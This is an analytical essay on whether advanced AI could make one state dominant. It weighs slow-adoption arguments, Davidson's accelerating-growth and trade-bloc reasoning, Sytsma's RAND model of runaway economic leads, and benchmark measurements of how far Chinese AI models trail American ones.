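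Kapoor and Narayanan have taken account of stronger AI in their more recent writing. In May 2026, they and three colleagues wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* about a demonstration in which Google's AI agents built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for describing a prompt of several thousand lines as a single prompt and for not releasing the code. But they accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

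In another post that month, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson, who accepts their argument about the economy, citing low unemployment, but thinks AI is dangerous in ways earlier technologies were not. They answer that their case about danger depends on defenders having access to the same tools as attackers and using them first, as happened with older programs that search software for flaws. They say it never depended on slow adoption, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

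This is a large concession for the argument about military power. A state's hackers are attackers too, and a small team could use a new model without retraining an army. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against the sudden cyber strike that Mitre described. Protection would have to come from stronger defences or from rivals getting similar AI soon, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that hostile states can match the best models within months. Their position depends on AI models spreading quickly between countries but changing most of the economy and the armed forces slowly. Both can be true, since copying a model is much easier than reorganising an army.

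### Why broad automation would favour large economies

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett say they expect AI to create far more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by doing research. They disagree with leaders of AI companies, who often say that AI's greatest benefits will come from research, such as curing diseases or designing new sources of energy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Erdil and Barnett's view "a big-if-true claim", because so many forecasts start with an intelligence explosion, followed by an industrial one.

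American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett credit private and public research with about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so there is much more ordinary work than research for AI to do.

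Erdil and Barnett also compare how output responds to labour and to research. In their figures, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, while 1 percent more research raises it by about a fifth as much. If AI doubled the supply of labour and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 52 percent. Doubling research instead would raise it by about 9 percent. Some economists estimate a larger effect for research, and under the highest estimate that Erdil and Barnett discuss, doubling it would raise output by 23 percent.

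The accounting probably does understate what research contributes. Firms buy more equipment partly because research has produced equipment worth buying, but the statistics count this as investment. Economic value is also a poor guide to military value, which is a bigger problem for the dispute about dominance. A research programme can be a tiny share of the economy and still change the balance of power. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in total at a time when the United States produced more than $200 billion of goods and services a year.

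Erdil and Barnett's doubts about an intelligence explosion are therefore more relevant here. They think improvements in software alone would have about a 50% chance of setting one off if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. How much a shortage of chips would slow progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, each input eventually becomes a bottleneck for the other. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow a figure of 0.7 from studies of workers and machines in American manufacturing.

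In a standard economic model that uses that figure and treats researchers and chips as equally important at the start, even an unlimited number of automated researchers would make research only about five times faster on the same chips. That is still slightly more than the fourfold speed-up that turns a six-month lag into a two-year gap. So a shortage of chips would rule out the most extreme versions of Aschenbrenner's argument, but a leader could still pull some way ahead.

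Another of their arguments now looks weaker. They predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research, because most research involves more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job required abstract reasoning alone. The others involve things like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. This still sounds right for medicine. But AI research, the one field of research that could start an intelligence explosion, happens mostly on computers, and in 2026 AI is speeding it up while most people's jobs remain much as they were. The order they predicted therefore looks wrong for AI research.

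If most of AI's value comes from broad automation, large economies gain more than leading laboratories do. A laboratory can own the best model, but broad automation also needs chips, electricity, machines and customers in every industry. A large economy has more work to automate and more income to invest in automating it.

The quality of the model also matters less than how widely firms use it. Suppose the leading country's AI can do work worth 20 percent of national output, and firms use it for a quarter of that work. A rival's weaker AI can do work worth 16 percent, but firms there use it for half. AI then does work worth 5 percent of output in the leading country and 8 percent in the rival.

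Erdil and Barnett also expect waves of automation to disrupt labour markets well before AI transforms science or the economy. Other governments would notice and could respond, so a rival would be much less likely to find itself suddenly helpless. Economic competition also has no obvious end point. *Against racing to AGI* says that there is no such thing as a GDP race, and that losing is less frightening when the loser may be able to catch up.

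The economic effects could still be large. Erdil and Barnett think growth could eventually be ten or more times faster than it is today, far beyond what most economists expect.

### AI that does the work of adopting AI

AI can already do some of the work of putting itself to use, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory or train an electrician. An agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer staff questions about them. If AI gets good enough at this, the long delays that Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor describe might shrink to a few years, or less in businesses that operate entirely on computers.

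The supply of AI is growing fast enough to make this plausible. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, each using a model as good as the best available. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

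Ding expects a country's advantage to come from a wide supply of engineers. If AI agents became competent engineers, that would challenge his theory more than a faster timetable would, because a country with enough chips could run as many agents as it needed and its colleges would matter less. The advantage would go to the country with the most computing power, currently the United States. Adoption would still matter most, but a lead in AI would make it easier.

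One reply is that a shortage of engineers was only one obstacle. The captains who resisted radio would have resisted it just as much if the navy had employed ten times as many electricians. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about modern workplaces in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks that AI can do, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or something else that AI doesn't change. In fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more arguments, leaving neither better off.

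But rules and habits are weaker obstacles in an emergency. The US Navy completed its change to radio after the First World War because several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson forced it to. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could suspend regulations, overrule reluctant officers, and create new units that had never worked any other way. The delays that governments accept in hospitals are weak evidence of what they would accept in a military race.

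Physical obstacles, such as the need for factories and workers, are harder to remove. Epoch AI points out that AI could help speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the supply chain and probably in many of the industries that serve that chain. Robots may eventually do the physical work as well, but factories have to build them first.

Two other exchanges bear less on this question than they seem to. *AI is not normal technology* grants that reliability lags and that adoption is slow in dangerous fields, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could be true without any country gaining power over another. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a critic suggested that the argument fails if AI eventually becomes better than people at nearly everything. One of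 the two Epoch authors replied that he expects this to happen and still thinks most of the value will come from ordinary work.

The claim that adoption must take decades now looks too strong for software and office work, given how much agents can already do there. It is more credible for factories and armed forces, although even there 40 years seems long. A lead matters more if adoption is faster, because a one-year head start is only a fortieth of a 40-year process but a quarter of a four-year one. But the leader would still have to stay ahead for those four years while its rival used its own AI to do the same work.

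## The case that economic growth alone could make one state dominant

A large enough economic lead could be dangerous even if nobody started a war, so the claim that AI's main effect is economic is less reassuring than the people who make it often intend. A country with 100 times its rival's output could match the rival's entire output with 1 percent of its own. It could build far larger armed forces without raising taxes, and outbid the rival for minerals, chips and allies.

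No great power is close to that position today. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output and China about 20 percent, according to Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, which makes the American economy about 1.25 times as large. Anyone who thinks growth alone could make one state dominant has to explain how that gap could become enormous and why the smaller economy would not catch up, as Germany and the United States once caught up with Britain.

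### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size never changes, so an American economy eight times as big as Britain's would still be eight times as big a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this if machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country can already use its output to build more machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. A bigger economy can also fund more research, which makes each worker more productive. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger.

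Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output. Suppose k is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20, so they initially grow at 3 percent and 2 percent a year. After 30 years the larger economy produces 30 / (1 − 0.9), or 300, and the smaller one produces 20 / (1 − 0.6), or 50.

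| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |

Most of the divergence comes late. The smaller country might see nothing alarming for 20 years, and ten years later it is one-sixth as rich as its rival.

No real economy could follow this equation for long, since it gives the larger country infinite output after about 33 years. Growth would eventually run into limits, and the smaller country, about 17 years behind on the same path, would then catch up unless the larger country stopped it.

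The lead could still be huge while it lasted. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent bigger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, that puts it 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as big as its rival's.

### Whether growth could get that fast

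An economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent a year. Davidson thinks advanced technology might eventually allow doubling times of weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the 2 percent or less in standard forecasts. Experts expected around 4 percent when assuming rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks. A newsletter summary of the same title adds that economists gave this rapid scenario a 14 percent chance by 2030. If it happened, the median economist expected 3.5 percent growth, which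 would double the economy in 20 years and make it 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so 14 percent may be too low. But that progress doesn't resolve the experts' main disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that they disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The survey is also an imperfect test of Davidson's argument. His feedback loop requires machines that can replace workers almost entirely, and AI that surpasses people at many tasks may still depend on them for the rest.

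Economic theory supports Davidson more than the survey does. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive. Better technology speeds up research directly, and higher output pays for more of it. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite.

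Six years seems very short, and the results of models like this one depend heavily on their assumptions about research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Researchers can only divide a problem into so many useful parts, so the billionth automated scientist may add very little. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to an explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

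The physical side of the loop starts from almost nothing. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and it can't grow much faster until companies build new factories. A shortage of precision gears currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times what factories make now. If each did one person's work, half a million robots would add about 0.3 percent to an American workforce of some 170 million. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, and better AI could help design factories. But a country would have to build vast numbers of robots before they noticeably sped up its growth, and its rivals would probably see the buildup.

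### The need for half the world's output

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. But countries trade, and each can use machines and ideas from the others, so a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. If the United States stopped trading while it produced 25 percent of world output, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

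He doubts that America could reach 50 percent of world output just by bargaining hard. A country whose share would shrink if it walked away cannot credibly threaten to do so, and the natural compromise is to divide the gains so that everyone keeps the same share. But he thinks a lead in AI might be enough, because Britain once increased its share of world output eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72 percent of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds.

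Britain's rise is a poor guide to whether economic growth alone could make one state dominant. Its share of world output grew from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and most of those four centuries came before the Industrial Revolution. Britain also started from a small share, and a state that already produces 25 percent of world output cannot multiply its share by eight. Even at its height, Britain produced a smaller share than China does now.

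An alliance could reach half of world output more easily than a single state could. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent. That passes the threshold, but at 3 percent growth their lead would be only about eight months. To turn that into a 128-fold advantage, the allies' output would have to double every five weeks. They would need a larger majority, or a rival bloc that was badly divided or had much worse AI. Division is plausible, since China, India, Brazil and the rest have never acted as a single bloc.

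Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on foreigners for some essential goods. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and if America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if growth were fast enough, it would soon make up the loss. It might also decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

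This depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. Suppose a leader with 60 percent of world output cut off trade, and its output fell to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's fell to half. The two sides would then have equal output. A leader in AI that relied on imported chip-making machines could easily lose the larger share.

Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together. If 51 people out of 100 could unite and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second point is convincing for a single country, but the danger seems real for an alliance, because the United States would produce about half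 of the bloc's output and its partners might well wonder if they would be outgrown next.

### Keeping technology at home

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to his argument. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones because they could adopt inventions that others had spent years developing. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it showed that the model performed better when it had more computing power to work out an answer, which helped other laboratories build similar systems. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers. Competitors can take apart any robot or phone that a company sells abroad to learn how it works.

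Davidson uses German factories to illustrate how ordinary business would spread the gains. If American companies had far better AI than anyone else, they would have abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. The companies would therefore sell their AI abroad, and it would teach workers in Germany to make advanced robots with the machines they already had. Those robots would build more robots, also in Germany. If several American companies were competing for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

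Both firms gain from such a sale, but it reduces America's share of future world output, because Germany learns how to make the new technology. No American company would have a reason to take that loss into account, so the government would have to forbid many profitable sales. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and customers might turn to Chinese AI instead. Davidson thinks a democratic country would find it hard to treat other democracies this way.

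He considers two situations in which someone might try to gain dominance through economic growth. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run the government and control trade. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian states by extending their existing export controls on AI chips.

How fast technology would spread also depends on what AI the other countries have. If the leader's AI were inventing things at 100 times the usual pace and its rivals had only human engineers, those engineers might spend a year taking apart a product that was already obsolete. If the rivals had AI that was nearly as good, they could copy much faster, and copying is usually easier than inventing because the finished product contains many clues. The argument for economic dominance therefore depends on the leader keeping its lead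 in AI, even though the growth itself takes place in factories.

A larger economy would give a state a technological lead only if it could stop other states from using its inventions. Some claims about economic size and power leave out this condition. The notes to a podcast episode, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having double a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the 30 years that economies have recently taken to double. By that reasoning, Germany, whose economy is about a sixth the size of America's, should be more than 70 years behind in technology. It isn't, because Germans can buy, study and improve on American inventions.

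### Claiming the resources of space

If growth eventually reached a ceiling, followers would catch up with the leader. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold. A country that temporarily reached 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system and keep that share permanently.

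Settling space could make an existing advantage permanent, but it is much less clear that it could create one. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all race is possible but leaves the question open. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, disagree. One thinks that, unless AGI had already settled the matter, whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the sun would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage, and that this is probably 10 to 35 years away. Another asks whether settling space would give the first mover any special advantage, beyond growth that already favours the biggest economy. Nobody has built such a collector yet, so there is little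 evidence for either view.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its competitors. But suppose it acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months before others matched its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital, the company would have to double its own every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would at first take about a year to double after AGI. He has since become less sceptical, because the company might have much better AI by the time it started building, but he still thinks it is unlikely to succeed.

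He is also cautious about countries. He thinks a leader that kept its technology at home could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but he doesn't know whether any leader will try this or how well it would work, so he isn't predicting that growth will make one country dominant.

### A model of a runaway lead

Sytsma's economic model for RAND goes further than Davidson's equation by describing how a lead might sustain itself even while technology spreads. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it across their economies, and how much hardware they have to run it.

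Each gap is a logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of zero means they are level, and a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Leaving out a temporary head start for the leader, the gaps change as follows when there is plenty of hardware:

- Change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- Change in the deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap
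- Change in the hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each of the three λ terms is the rate at which one gap would grow or shrink without the influence of the others. A negative value means the gap shrinks, as the follower imitates and invests. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience and data that improve it (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first line.

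An intelligence explosion can produce a runaway lead. In this model, that means λx is positive and the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma's more original result is that the lead can run away even when each gap would shrink on its own, because the gaps can widen one another faster than they close. With ample hardware, this happens if βρ > λxλz. With scarce hardware, it happens if βμ > λx(λh + μ).

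One of Sytsma's examples, the "stable gap", shows how much hardware matters. In it, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

| Hardware | Force widening the gap | Force closing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | βρ = 0.08 | λxλz = 0.0225 | Diverges |
| Scarce | βμ = 0.010 | λx(λh + μ) = 0.015 | Does not diverge |

In this example, when hardware is ample, a technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of about 2.7, which sustains a technology gap of about 3.6, so the lead keeps growing. When chips and power are scarce, a technology gap of 1 sustains a hardware gap of only 0.5, which sustains a technology gap of about 0.67, so the lead slowly shrinks.

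A shortage of hardware restrains the leader rather weakly. With these values, the gap would take about 30 years to halve, which could feel permanent to the follower. If the leader put more of its extra income into hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, the gap would start to widen. The shortage restrains the leader at first, but it can later keep the follower out if the leader can afford to build much faster.

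This is why Sytsma thinks the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was less informative about economic competition than many people assumed. A laboratory can match American models through clever engineering even if its country has fewer chips and uses AI less than the United States does. By the same reasoning, China could gain the advantage if it builds and deploys faster than the United States, even if it never has the best model.

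### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of three months to two years. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

The gap was of the kind that closes in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the case. In many of the others, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years:

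| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs diverged at all. In a model like this, the same forces act on small and large gaps, so a small self-reinforcing lead also becomes enormous, but takes longer.

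A hundredfold gap in economic output between great powers would be unprecedented. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years to reach it. If the leader then spent 10 percent of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Only 82 runs reached it without one. In 80 of those, the leader kept turning its extra income into hardware, and in the other two, wide deployment was enough. Deployment alone rarely works because the leader soon runs short of hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

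Sytsma then tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that the strongest version of each policy prevented.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
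|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in cases with an explosion and 6.9 years in cases without one. If the follower acted earlier, denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of cases with an explosion. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Force clearly matters too, since weak denial prevented the gap in only 30 percent of cases without an explosion.

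### How much the simulations can prove

One country becomes 100 times richer than its rival under 40 to 60 percent of the assumptions that Sytsma sampled. He does not present these shares as forecasts, and they would have been different if he had sampled from different ranges.

The results depend mostly on the range chosen for one parameter, λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws made technology leads self-reinforcing by assumption. Given the ranges of the other parameters, all of those runs had to diverge. In the remaining 1,500 or so runs, technology leads faded by themselves, as they have in the past. More than half of those runs converged, and only about 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap. The model is therefore much better evidence that an intelligence explosion could have huge economic effects than that ordinary reinvestment could make one country dominant.

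The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation might speed up software research. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader while the rest spreads. The one-quarter share is close to a guess, and if only a tenth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 0.21, and about 41 percent of draws would be self-reinforcing.

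The calculation also seems to confuse two kinds of lead. A bloc whose research is four times faster than its rival's pulls away at a steady rate. A positive λx describes a stronger lead, which grows faster the further ahead the bloc gets. Eth and Davidson give separate reasons for expecting progress to accelerate, but the fourfold speed-up used here does not show that it will.

A run can also count as diverging while the gap is still small. Runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap ended with the leader only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower, on average. That is roughly the ratio of American to Chinese output today, which does not let the United States dominate China. Under Sytsma's equations, even this gap would eventually become vast, but only if nothing changed for many decades. He notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very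 large size.

The results for the follower's policies need similar care. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx averages about 0.25 in the self-reinforcing draws, so the policy was bound to fail in most of them. A policy with a larger effect would have done better. The 92.8 percent success rate without an explosion comes from only about 80 runs. It is also hard to see how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such a policy. Today, the richer United States imposes export controls on China. The follower would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, as China hopes to do with its dominance in refining rare earth metals.

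Sytsma's model has no third countries, so it cannot show how alliances would affect the outcome. Alliances might help the leader by giving it more factories and customers, or help the follower if enough countries feared the leader and pooled their resources. The model also assumes that AGI does what its owners want. When Sytsma relaxed the assumption that AI can replace people completely, a runaway lead was still possible, but deployment contributed less to the gap while human workers remained important.

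Neither Sytsma nor Davidson models the use of force. A real follower that saw the gap widening could sabotage the leader's data centres, or threaten war while its own forces were still strong enough to matter. Sytsma says explicitly that the model traces income, not military or geopolitical power. One nuclear state can be far richer than another without being able to dominate it. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, which could destroy its cities. A much richer America might eventually pay for defences that removed the threat, but its dominance would then depend on those defences working, not on growth alone.

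## How long a lead in AI lasts

For most of 2026, the best Chinese AI models have been about four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the month and the test. If followers keep reaching each milestone within months of the leader, the leader has little time to rearm or outgrow its rivals. If the gap grows, both Aschenbrenner's military argument and Sytsma's runaway economic lead become more plausible.

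### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI calculates that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models were seven months behind US models on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

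p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then checks when American models were at the follower's level. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

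The tests that DeepSeek chose to report made V4 look only about two months behind. CAISI committed itself to its tests before seeing any results, and it included some with unpublished questions, which developers cannot easily train their models to answer. The gap was much larger on those:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (public) | 96% | 96% |
| PhD-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
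| Fixing software bugs (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Translating programs into another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79% | 46% |

Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it hardly distinguishes them. This is a reason to distrust headlines that give the gap as a percentage. A small percentage gap can exist alongside a lag of many months. Stanford University's AI Index said in spring 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent, as Business Today (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.

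The newest comparison shows the gap widening. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by early December, American companies held all of the top ten places in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was only 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to private questions and complex tasks, so the two figures are not quite comparable. It is more worrying for China that the best American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1, though one strong Chinese release could reverse much of that.

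Open-weight models are a similar distance behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, slightly more than the three months it had found for earlier years. The method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if its score is plausibly as high. A stricter version gives a lag of six months.

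The leading Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so the Chinese gap and the open-weight gap are now largely measured on the same models. Any country with enough chips can therefore use AI about as good as China's, which makes it harder for one state to get far ahead of all the others.

The lag also varies by task. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at building web pages. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28.

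### What the visible gap leaves out

These measures all give the backward gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) contrasts this with the forward gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. When Kimi K3 came out, its backward gap on Epoch AI's index was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But scaling01 expected Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai to need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The trend for Chinese models as a whole implied 11 months.

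The forward gap is more relevant to military dominance, because it is the time during which only the leader has a given capability. But it has to be forecast, and this forecast is based on trends from a few models.

Neither figure fully accounts for unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 15 weeks later. Adding those 15 weeks to Kimi K3's backward gap would give a lead of eight or nine months. That is probably too long, since Chinese companies have unreleased models too. But scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing before a release, so the true American lead is probably longer than the public one, perhaps by a month or two.

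### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

The best-known case of a follower catching up is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right, then published both the method and the weights. R1 briefly matched the best American model on the Stanford index's measure, and the shock caused American technology stocks to lose $1 trillion in value, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

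DeepSeek did not stay level with American companies, although many people had concluded that an American lead could disappear at any time. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, scored lower on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3 had that April. When V4 followed in April 2026, DeepSeek admitted that it was three to six months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Kimi K3 revived talk of parity in July, but by December American companies had pulled ahead again. In three years, China has suddenly narrowed the gap several times but has never taken a lasting lead.

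The main change since R1 is that more Chinese companies can do this. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three leading American ones, and in 2026 Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have each spent time near the top of the Chinese rankings. A mistake by one laboratory is less likely to put a follower out of the race if it has many others, although they all have to share a smaller supply of chips.

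R1 is good evidence that a rival can copy a new method within months if it knows roughly what the method is and can afford the computing power. It is weaker evidence about methods that the leader keeps secret or that need far more chips than the rival has.

### How followers catch up

Published research helped DeepSeek, but the leading American companies now publish much less. According to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code, the size of their models or how much data they use. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code.

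Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, as Segal points out, and many of the best have gone to the United States. But The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to America has fallen by 89 percent. The decline would weaken the American lead gradually, whereas a senior researcher who returned to China could pass on an important method at once.

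Stealing a model's weights would close the gap fastest, but perhaps not for long. Suppose China stole the best American model and then improved it at half the American pace. China would be level on the day of the theft and six months behind a year later. To stay level, it would have to keep stealing models or steal the research methods too.

Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. They might have a stronger model write worked solutions for their own model to imitate, or have it grade their model's answers. This saves them much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. The Decoder reported that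 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

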